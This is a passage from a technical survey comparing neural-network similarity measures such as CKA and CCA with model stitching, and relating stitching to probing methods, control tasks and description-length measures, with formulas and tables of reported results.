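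$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(u_i^{\top}v_j)^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^{\top}v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CKA and CCA both add up the same overlaps between directions, but CKA weights each overlap by how much the activations vary in those directions. SVCCA and PWCCA, two variants of CCA, are compromises. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variance before it looks for correlations, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlated directions that account for more of a layer's activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that SVCCA loses some of CCA's invariance, because stretching a layer can change which directions SVCCA keeps.

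A linear connector can undo any invertible linear map, and it can also discard a direction by multiplying it by zero. A 1×1 convolution is more limited because it can't undo a shuffle of the positions in an image grid. CKA stays at 1 if the same shuffle is applied to every image's activations, because the shuffle is a rotation of the full list of activations. Bansal and colleagues count this difference in favour of stitching, because the shuffle destroys the image's spatial structure.

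### Useless coordinates and faint labels

Bansal and colleagues also imagine adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. They argue that this lowers CKA without changing the representation in any meaningful way. They give no figure, but we can work one out. Suppose the original representation has $d$ uncorrelated features with variance 1, and the $m$ added coordinates also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with everything else. With enough inputs, $A^{\top}A/n$ is the identity matrix of size $d$, $B^{\top}B/n$ is the identity matrix of size $d+m$, and $A^{\top}B/n$ is the identity matrix of size $d$ followed by $m$ columns of zeros. Hence

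$$\text{CKA} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d+m}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{d+m}}.$$

For $d = 512$ and $m = 1000$, CKA is 0.58. The best stitch from the enlarged representation loses nothing, because the connector can copy the 512 features and multiply the rest by zero. CCA stays at 1, because each of the narrower layer's 512 directions has a perfect match.

The drop in CKA depends on the variance $v$ of the useless coordinates, because $mv^2$ replaces $m$ under the root in the last formula. CKA stays above 0.999 when $v = 0.01$ but falls to 0.07 when $v = 10$. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar effect, in which strong irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

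CCA also falls if each layer has useless coordinates of its own. With $s$ shared directions and $m$ private ones on each side, all of variance 1, CKA and CCA both equal $s/(s+m)$. For example, two ten-class classifiers could share nine directions that separate the classes and have 503 private ones each. Both indices would be about 0.02, yet stitching could work perfectly from either network to the other.

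Stitching can also fail when CKA and CCA are high. This happens when the label affects the activations only slightly. In the earlier example, the receiver has a faint label and one irrelevant feature, while the sender has only the irrelevant feature. That feature accounts for nearly all the variance, so CKA is above 0.9999. CCA is 1. But no connector can predict the label better than chance.

### Disagreements between trained networks

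Bansal and colleagues compared CKA with stitching on trained networks. Their summary gives these results:

| Difference between the networks | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Varies, can be 0 | Penalty up to 3% |
| Self-supervised or supervised training | 0.35 to 0.9 | Penalty up to 5% |
| Amount of training data | Can be 0 | Better sender improves the receiver |
| Width | Can be 0.7 | Better sender improves the receiver |

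They conclude that self-supervised and supervised networks differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. The useless-coordinates example shows how this could happen, but the scores alone don't confirm it, because networks that relied on different cues to the same class might also have a low CKA and stitch well.

One reason given for preferring stitching is that its results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. This is a weak reason to trust stitching as a test of that same intuition. A stronger argument is that CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which of two representations is more useful, whereas stitching can at least show that one can replace the other but not vice versa.

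To explain the CKA of 0 between initialisations, they cite work by Thao Nguyen and colleagues on very wide and deep networks. In these networks, large blocks of layers resemble each other but not the corresponding blocks in another network. Nguyen and colleagues later traced the blocks to a few dominant data points. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a handful of unusual images rather than from how the networks represent typical ones.

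### Changing CKA without changing function

Csiszárik and colleagues measured CKA between the connector's output and the receiver's own activations while they trained the connector on the task loss. In a small convolutional network, CKA fell as the stitched network improved, and it varied widely between runs. CCA could not track the training at all, because the connector is a linear map and linear maps don't change CCA.

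They then stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and added a term to the loss that penalised high CKA. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 in ordinary stitches between ResNets, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Two connectors can therefore work equally well and differ greatly in CKA.

Training a connector to maximise CKA doesn't ensure that the receiver can use its output. Rotating that output leaves CKA unchanged, but the receiver's late layers generally can't use the rotated activations.

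Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove how far CKA can fall when only some activations move. Take a layer's centred activations, keep a set $S$ containing a fraction $\rho$ of them in place, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

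$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the activations in $S$ and $D$ estimates how many dimensions the original activations effectively occupy.

For example, suppose ten equally common classes form tight clusters at equal distances from each other, so $D = 9$. If one class moves away, $\rho = 0.9$. The first factor is 9, the second is 1/81 and the third is 3, so CKA approaches 1/3. The ten centres are still affinely independent, so a linear connector can move the class back and the stitch loses nothing.

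Davari and colleagues found an even larger drop in CKA in a network trained on CIFAR-10. In the last layer before the output, they moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA fell almost to 0, although the same classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly. Moving the activations for a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA sharply, though they had to be moved much further.

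Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they maximised the CKA between all layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They also made a heat map of the CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training does not optimise for particular CKA values, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. But the experiments show that a network's behaviour cannot be inferred from its CKA values alone.

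### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging a similarity index by whether it responds to changes that affect function (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They first ran both tests on BERT, a language model.

The specificity test checked whether a measure ignores differences due only to random initialisation, using BERT models that differed in nothing else. PWCCA failed because it put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, putting corresponding layers in the two models closer together than layers a few steps apart in one model.

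To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable by a given index once the distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between models with different initialisations. They also tracked how accurately a linear probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

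| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA failed this test for the same reason it failed in the faint-label example. Its value depends mostly on the few components with the most variance.

Ding and colleagues then used rank correlations to test each index. They took the most accurate representation in a set as the reference and checked whether representations further from it by a given index also differed more from it in accuracy. When the set varied in depth and initialisation, the correlation for accuracy on the film reviews was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.83 for PWCCA. When it varied in deleted components and initialisation, the correlations were 0.75, 0.86 and 0.87 respectively. They recommended Procrustes distance because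 it did consistently well.

They also tested whether distances on ordinary data predict behaviour on unusual data, which matters for detecting shortcuts. Among 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same starting point, the distances had correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 with accuracy on a set of misleading sentence pairs. But among 100 image classifiers trained from scratch, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were only 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance.

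Balogh and Jelasity reran the sensitivity and specificity tests on ResNets and vision transformers, and included direct matching. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the range of rank correlations with linear probe accuracy across the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

| Index | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63–0.90 | 0.86–0.99 |
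| PWCCA | 0.78–0.95 | 0.42–0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72–0.86 | about 0–0.99 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 0.75–0.91 | about 0–0.98 |

The results again show the weaknesses of CKA and PWCCA, but they also undermine the recommendation to use Procrustes distance, whose specificity was close to zero in one setting. The most consistent measure was the accuracy of a network stitched by direct matching. This is partly expected because the test compares that accuracy with another accuracy on the same task.

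These tests measure function by probe accuracy. Two networks that identify birds equally well, one by song and the other by appearance, would count as functionally identical. An index that put them far apart would score worse on the tests, even though the networks do use different cues. Direct matching's good results are therefore evidence that it tracks linear recoverability, not that it detects shared features. The rerun did not include task-loss training, so it provides no evidence about that method.

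### When similar geometry goes with similar function

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega also compared geometry with function, using the 12,459 pairs of layers on which they measured the asymmetry of stitching. The 58 networks were image classifiers with 14 architectures. To measure representational similarity, they fitted a map from one layer's activations to the other's and computed the share of variance it explained:

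$$1 - \frac{\min_{\psi}\,\mathbb{E}\|Z_2 - \psi(Z_1)\|^2}{\text{Var}(Z_2)}.$$

They did this in both directions and kept the lower value. The map $\psi$ could be a rotation, a rotation with uniform scaling, or any affine map. Each family contains the one before it, so the best achievable score cannot fall from one to the next, and it rose for every pair.

CKA correlated closely with the score for rotation with uniform scaling, changes that don't affect CKA. Across pairs of layers, the squared correlation ($R^2$) with that score was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two layers rank the distances between inputs, and 0.650 for SVCCA. These figures come only from fully connected networks, because CKA doesn't account for the spatial layout that a 1×1 convolution must preserve.

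CKA is therefore a good proxy for how well two layers can reconstruct each other under a rigid map. But reconstruction includes irrelevant variation. In the useless-coordinates example, even an affine map from the original 512 features can explain only 34% of the variance in the enlarged representation, so Almudévar and Ortega's score is at most 0.34 although the stitch is perfect.

Trained networks showed the same pattern. Almudévar and Ortega counted functional similarity as high if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Nearly all pairs with representational similarity close to 1 met this standard, but so did many pairs with low similarity. For supervised image classifiers, then, very high representational similarity is good evidence that one layer can replace another, but low similarity is only weak evidence that it can't. Almudévar and Ortega did not test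 transformers or stitch between fully connected and convolutional networks.

Even high similarity is weak evidence that two whole networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues showed this in their two-layer linear networks by moving at random among weights that solve a task perfectly, then using linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. On average, the fit was only slightly better when the two networks computed the same function. It depended mainly on whether the hidden layers also carried irrelevant parts of the input. The fit tended to be good if the source carried them, but was poor if only the target did, because the source lacked the information to predict them.

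RSA scores also fluctuated unpredictably when a hidden layer could carry irrelevant information. They became stable only for solutions that minimized certain norms, such as the total size of the weights, which fixes the geometry up to rotation. But minimizing a different norm gave a different geometry for the same function, so even then a similarity below 1 did not imply a difference in function.

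The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. One can also add hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero, an actual example of Bansal and colleagues' useless coordinates. The network's outputs stay the same however much the new units vary.

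### Errors from small samples

Some disagreements are simply estimation errors. The CKA of 0.58 in the useless-coordinates example assumes far more inputs than units. With Gaussian features and noise, the usual estimate from $n$ inputs is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+m}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{n+d+m}{n+d}},$$

which gives 0.61 for 10,000 inputs but 0.75 for 1,000. Chance correlations between the many units push the estimate up. For two completely unrelated layers with 512 units each, the estimate from 512 inputs would be about 0.5, although the true value is 0.

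*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and shows that the usual estimate can be off by a substantial factor, even with a very large sample, if the number of units grows with the number of inputs. Debiased CKA, which corrects the terms in the formula separately and can be negative, is a partial remedy. In experiments with language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise or scrambling the pairing between inputs falsely increased ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

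The shuffling correction that Gröger and colleagues applied to the evidence for convergence works with any similarity index. It sets scores below a threshold, near the top of the range of shuffled scores, to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. In the example with 1,000 inputs, shuffling would still give a CKA of about 0.45, so the 0.75 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

Calibration makes scores from layers of different widths more comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of irrelevant variation. Even with unlimited data, the useless coordinates would lower CKA to 0.58.

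### Different questions

Once such errors are ruled out, the measures mostly don't contradict each other. CKA measures whether the strongest patterns of variation in two layers arrange the inputs alike. CCA measures how many directions the layers share, however weak those directions are. Stitching tests whether the receiver's late layers can get the right answers from the sender's activations. As the examples show, a pair of layers can have any combination of high and low scores. The results conflict only if every score is read as a measure of whether two networks "represent the same thing".

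CKA, though, can also miss the differences in cues that stitching misses. If two networks group the same images into ten tight, equally spaced clusters, the CKA between them is close to 1, whichever cues they used to form the clusters. Even the random clusters that Smith and colleagues stitched into a digit classifier would have a CKA above 0.99 with a layer that separated the ten digits perfectly, because the cluster centres are nearly equidistant and the noise around them is small. In late layers, a high CKA and a successful stitch can therefore have the same cause, and their agreement adds little evidence that the networks share learned features.

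## The connector as a probe

Unlike CKA and CCA, stitching trains a map to recover labels from the sender's frozen activations, as probing does. Language model researchers have argued since 2019 about what a probe's accuracy shows, and most of their arguments also apply to connectors.

### The same formula with a different readout

Let $r$ be the sender's representation. A linear probe computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with a fixed function called softmax. Its lowest achievable loss is

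$$\inf_{A,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(A\,r(x)+b),\, y\big)\big].$$

With an affine connector, the stitched loss is

$$\inf_{A,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g_{>\ell}(A\,r(x)+b),\, y\big)\big].$$

A stitched network differs from an ordinary probe only in what follows the trained map. It is therefore a probe on the sender, with the receiver's late layers as a fixed nonlinear readout.

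The connector often has fewer parameters than a probe. In the ResNet-20 example it has 1,056, while a linear probe on the same 8,192 activations would have 81,930. But a stitched network can compute things that no linear probe can. In the example with two coin flips, a linear probe on the early representation gets at most three of the four cases right. Stitching that representation into the same layer of the same network gets all four right with the identity map as the connector, because the next layer compares the coins. A successful stitch therefore shows that a linear map followed by this particular receiver's late layers can recover the labels. Except at the last cut, it doesn't show that the labels are linearly recoverable from the sender.

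Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage at early layers, where linear probes do badly even on good networks. They describe stitching as a "happy middle" between plugging the sender in with no connector and retraining the receiver's late layers. They add that a probe's score can't be interpreted as a measure of compatibility, whereas a stitch tests whether one network's layers can work with another's.

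A more powerful readout makes stitching useful for testing whether an early layer has kept what later layers need, but it also makes it harder to attribute the result to the representation. Freezing the readout stops it from adapting to the sender, but it may still perform most of the computation that produces the result.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. They studied ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags.

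For comparison, Hewitt and Liang built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "the" is assigned the plural noun tag, every "the" in the training and test sentences counts as a plural noun. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

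| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its slight advantage on real tags may therefore come from its capacity.

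Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures give this objection some support. On random tags, the same linear probe scored about 65% with ELMo's second layer, 71% with the first and 76% with an untrained network, so the control score depends on the representation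 as well as the probe.

### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the Shannon information that a representation $R$ carries about a linguistic property $T$. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is a probe's cross-entropy, then

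$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

They then show that this makes probing nearly pointless. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so a sentence can be recovered from its vectors, which therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Researchers would learn something about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, and they mention Xu and colleagues' usable information as a possible way to define that ease.

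They also object to the control tasks themselves. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" is both a noun and a verb), but in the control task each word has only one tag, so a lookup table with no trained parameters would be the best possible "probe" for it. Selectivity also penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fixed vectors that ignore context reduced it to 0.39. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than the fixed vectors. With perfect probes BERT could never do worse, so where it did, the cause must be the difficulty of learning to extract the information from limited data.

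Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty. Imagine that Alice knows the representations and their labels, Bob knows only the representations, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends the labels in blocks. She encodes the first block without a model. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With $K$ classes and block boundaries $t_1 < \cdots < t_S = n$, the total length is

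$$t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. Another version counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, and gives similar results.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, including the description of the probe itself, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and only 163 for the real ones. On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% for random tags and 97.5% for real ones, and the description lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. Description length therefore separated the two tasks clearly, without restricting the probe by hand.

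One could apply the same measure to a connector by recording how quickly the stitched network improves with more training images. This might distinguish networks that need only a simple translation from those that need a more complex one. It would probably not help when the sender's classes form tight clusters, because a few images per class would be enough to locate the centres, wherever the connector has to send them.

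The most expressive connector doesn't always score highest. Besides linear maps and small nonlinear networks, Mai and colleagues tried connectors built from the sender's next layer with a small number of trainable adjustments. These can combine information from different image patches, but they often did worse than the small networks. Mai and colleagues suggest that a stitch may benefit from some mismatch, because a connector that perfectly reproduced the receiver's activations would leave little room to combine the two models' strengths. If so, the highest-scoring connector need not be the one that reproduces those activations most accurately.

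### Information that a network holds but does not need

Even an ideal probe can't show whether a network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed all the models for tense on new sentences.

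For one architecture, the probe identified the tense in 82.8% of sentences when the model had trained only on the past tense, and in 82.9% when it had trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but stayed above chance and nearly equal.

Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which a model had to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Models with smaller representations retained less information about it.

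More recent work finds the same gap in much larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing shared features changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B's full activations reached its ceiling at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

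A linear probe can also fail to find information that is there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a representation contains some information, whether a linear map can decode it, and how much data or complexity the decoding takes. Whether the network uses the information is a separate question.

### Maps that can align anything

Causal abstraction has the same problem, even though it changes a network's activations and observes the effect on its output. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. Researchers therefore have to restrict the map, but there is no agreed principle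 for how much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and point out that the debate about probes never resolved it.

A similar result for stitching takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the sender gives every input different activations. For each class $y$, choose an activation $a_y$ that the receiver classifies as $y$. An unrestricted connector can then satisfy

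$$s(r(x)) = a_{y(x)}$$

for every input $x$, so the stitched network makes no errors. The labels $y(x)$ can be anything, including random noise. The invertible map that Lenc and Vedaldi described recovers the receiver's own activations, whereas this connector can make the receiver give any answers at all.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a map trained on limited data will work on new inputs. In the experiment with sentences about two people, the nonlinear maps failed when test sentences contained names absent from training. But requiring maps to generalise isn't always a safeguard, because on a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on new examples with an untrained network.

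The general proof doesn't hold if the map is restricted to linear functions, but the problem remains. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it never affects the output. But a linear alignment map can combine its direction with one that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Interventions through this map make it look as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are". The researchers also found such spurious links in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

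A connector can do the same between two networks, with no need for an extra neuron. Suppose a linear probe on the sender separates two classes by whether $w^{\top}z + c$ is positive or negative. Suppose also that the receiver's activation space contains a point $p$ and a direction $d$ such that the receiver gives one answer at $p + td$ for every positive $t$ and the other for every negative $t$. Then the affine connector

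$$s(z) = p + (w^{\top}z + c)\,d$$

makes the stitched network give exactly the same answers as the probe. The sender's direction $w$ and the receiver's direction $d$ need not have anything to do with each other. In the song network, $w$ could separate wrens from robins by pitch, while $d$ in the appearance network changes the colour of the plumage. Unlike the argument about moving class centres, this doesn't require clusters. It requires only that the sender's classes are linearly separable and that the receiver has a suitable line.

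The restriction to linear maps is open to dispute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps between brains and models too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive. Both objections can apply to stitching, because a linear connector may miss a genuine correspondence between nonlinear codes and also create a spurious one between unrelated directions.

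### Which control answers which doubt

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. For stitching, it matters a lot whether each image gets its own random label or all images in a class get the same new label.

Giving each image a random label tests memorisation, and a small connector should fail. Specifying one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. The ResNet-20 connector has 1,056 numbers, which hold about 34,000 bits when stored at 32 bits each. By a counting argument, almost certainly no setting of the connector fits more than about half of the random labels, and training would probably fit far fewer. This limit applies however powerful the receiver's frozen layers are, but not to an unrestricted affine connector between the same layers, which has 67 million adjustable numbers.

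Specifying a permutation of ten classes takes only 22 bits. The connector can send each class as a whole to a new target without memorising any image, which is how a digit classifier stitched to itself could learn shifted labels. Failure on random labels therefore isn't evidence that a connector can't permute the classes, and a researcher who ran only that control could wrongly conclude that it can't.

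Hewitt and Liang's control lies between these two, since it gives each word a random label and uses that label for every occurrence of the word. A similar control for images would take a dataset with 100 fine classes in 20 coarse groups and reassign each fine class to a random group. If the connector did much worse with the random groups, its success with the real ones would depend on how the sender arranges the fine classes, not only on whether it separates them.

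*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design controls around a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests whether the probe can recover position. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe finds anything besides position. With the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes.

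One possible control for stitching is to shuffle labels among images with the same background colour. This would change nothing in the correlated digit images, because all images with a given background colour already have the same label. The control would therefore score as high as the real task, which would show that we can't use these images to tell whether the connector relies on anything besides colour.

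| Control | Doubt that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Untrained sender | The stitch may not need anything the sender learned |
| Random label for each image | The connector may memorise training images |
| Random group for each fine class | The stitch may need only separable fine classes |
| Permuted class labels | The connector may rewire the classes |
| Labels shuffled within a shared cue | The connector may rely only on that cue |

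These controls aren't interchangeable. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent, but an untrained sender isn't random in that sense, because its activations still depend on the image. Insulla and colleagues propose measuring "unwanted learning" with a stitch from an untrained network. This measures what the connector and receiver can do without a trained sender, but it can miss the rewiring that becomes possible once the sender has separated the classes.

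### Can the network use it, and does it?

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Stitching has an advantage here because the receiver's trained layers turn the sender's activations into answers. If the cut is early enough for the receiver's processing to matter, success shows that the receiver can use the connector's output. That may be enough for someone who wants to build a working hybrid from existing networks.

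But the defence applies only to the receiver. The stitched network is $g_{>\ell} \circ s \circ f_{\le k}$, which doesn't include the sender's late layers, $f_{>k}$. Replacing them with layers that don't use the information would leave the stitching score unchanged, so the score can't show whether the sender uses it.

For example, one could use the model trained only on past-tense sentences as the sender and a tense classifier as the receiver. The stitch might work well because the sender's activations indicate tense, even though using tense would not have helped the sender in training. The same applies to any digit shapes that pass through the colour network's early layers. To find out what information the sender uses, one has to restore its own late layers, change the information in its activations and see whether its outputs change.

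## Success criteria beyond task accuracy

Researchers have proposed several stricter tests of a stitch than task accuracy. They add a better baseline, stitch in both directions, compare individual predictions, train the connector on specially generated inputs, swap parts of activations between networks, or choose a harder task. Each method rules out some, but not all, of the false positives described so far.

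### A connector inside one network

To measure how much of the task a connector learns on its own, Mai and colleagues stitched each model to itself using an identical connector, cut and training. If a network stitched from two different models does no better than these baselines, the connector alone can account for any gain over the intact networks.

The table gives accuracy on the satellite photographs for cuts after layer 22 of 24. It includes stitches with CLIP, the weakest of the three models here.

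| Sender into receiver | Stitched | Sender with connector | Receiver with connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2 into CLIP | 71.9 | 69.9 | 60.7 |
| CLIP into DINOv2 | 64.0 | 60.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 into CLIP | 71.9 | 68.9 | 60.7 |
| CLIP into SigLIP2 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 68.9 |

Every stitched network scores 2 to 3 points above the sender's own baseline, and DINOv2 does equally well with SigLIP2's last layers and with CLIP's. The score at this cut depends almost entirely on the sender, so comparing it with the receiver's baseline is misleading. For example, DINOv2 stitched into CLIP scores 11 points above CLIP's baseline, while CLIP stitched into DINOv2 scores 6 points below DINOv2's.

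Mai and colleagues interpret the remaining gain as a fusion of the two models' strengths. The evidence for this is modest at layer 22, where the first two stitches beat the better baseline by only about two standard errors on 1,612 test images. The gains are larger at layer 14, where stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 reached 68.0%, compared with 59.7% and 62.0% for the baselines. Even with CLIP as the sender, stitching at that layer beat both baselines.

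At earlier cuts the baseline may be too low. Inserting a connector into DINOv2 at layer 6 gave 41.5%, below the 46.7% of a linear probe on the intact model, even though a connector that roughly copied its input would have left the network about as good as before. A stitched network may therefore beat this baseline only because its training happened to go better.

Another experiment separates translation from task learning more directly. Mai and colleagues trained connectors to match final features on 1.1 million general images, without labels, and then fitted a linear probe to the stitched network's final features. On the satellite photographs, stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 22 yielded 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when the connector had trained on satellite images and 53.5% for SigLIP2 alone. The general-purpose connector can't have learned the satellite categories, so it must have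 translated something the probe could use.

Neither control detects when two networks rely on different cues. In the coloured-digit experiments, the colour-only sender did slightly better when stitched into the digit network than the digit network did when stitched to itself, so it passes the same-network baseline.

### Stitching in both directions

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* scores stitching in both directions and keeps the lower score. This excludes stitches that succeed only because the sending representation contains more information about the task. With affine connectors, it also excludes most stitches from late layers into early ones.

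However, a difference between the two directions can be hard to interpret. In *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, Bagheri (2026) trained networks to write their intermediate activations in a shared format, so that the networks could exchange activations without a fitted connector. Two families of image classifier, ResNets and ConvNeXts, each received the other's activations. The score measured how well the receiver recovered its target output, with higher values better. ConvNeXts scored 0.48 with their own activations and 0.36 with those of ResNets, while ResNets scored 0.39 with their own and 0.47 with those of ConvNeXts. Bagheri notes that the asymmetry could come from the quality of the sender's information or from the receiver's sensitivity to foreign activations.

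Many false positives occur in both directions. The colour and digit networks stitched almost perfectly both ways, even at the earliest cut. Random clusters could also pass both ways at a late cut if their "late layers" were a rule that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. A connector could then map a digit classifier's well-separated activations to those centres as easily as it maps the clusters into the classifier.

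### Agreement on individual examples

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a stitched network gives the receiver's answers or only equally good ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore compare the two networks' class probabilities on each test image. If $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the probability vectors of the receiver and the stitched network, their agreement is

$$\frac{g(x)^{\top}h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^{\top}g(x),\; h(x)^{\top}h(x)\big)}.$$

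The agreement is 1 if the two networks' probability vectors are identical and 0 if the networks are certain of different classes. The denominator stops confidently classified images from dominating the average. The measure also depends on confidence, so if the receiver gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the stitched network gives them 1 and 0, the agreement is 0.8, although both networks choose the same class.

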